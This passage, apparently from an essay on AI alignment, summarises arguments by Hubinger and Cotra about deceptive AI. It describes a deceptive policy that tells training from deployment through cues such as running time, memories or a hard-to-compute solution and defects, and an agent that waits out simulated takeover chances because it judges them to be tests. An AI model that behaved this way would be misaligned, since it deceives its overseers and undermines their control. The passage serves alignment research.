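Hubinger and colleagues doubt that developers could eliminate every detectable difference between training and deployment. Eliminating them would prevent developers from giving the system truly new problems. Subtle differences would also remain, such as a longer running time, more accumulated memories, or the solution to a mathematical problem that was too hard to compute during training. They add that a deceptive policy that couldn't tell training from deployment might still gamble and defect at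 random.

Cotra points out that developers cannot safely include a real opportunity to take control from humanity in training. They can simulate one or penalise failed attempts, but she expects penalties to favour patience, because people cannot penalise an attempt that succeeds. An agent that refuses in every simulation may have learned to leave people in control, or it may have learned that an apparent opportunity is probably a test.
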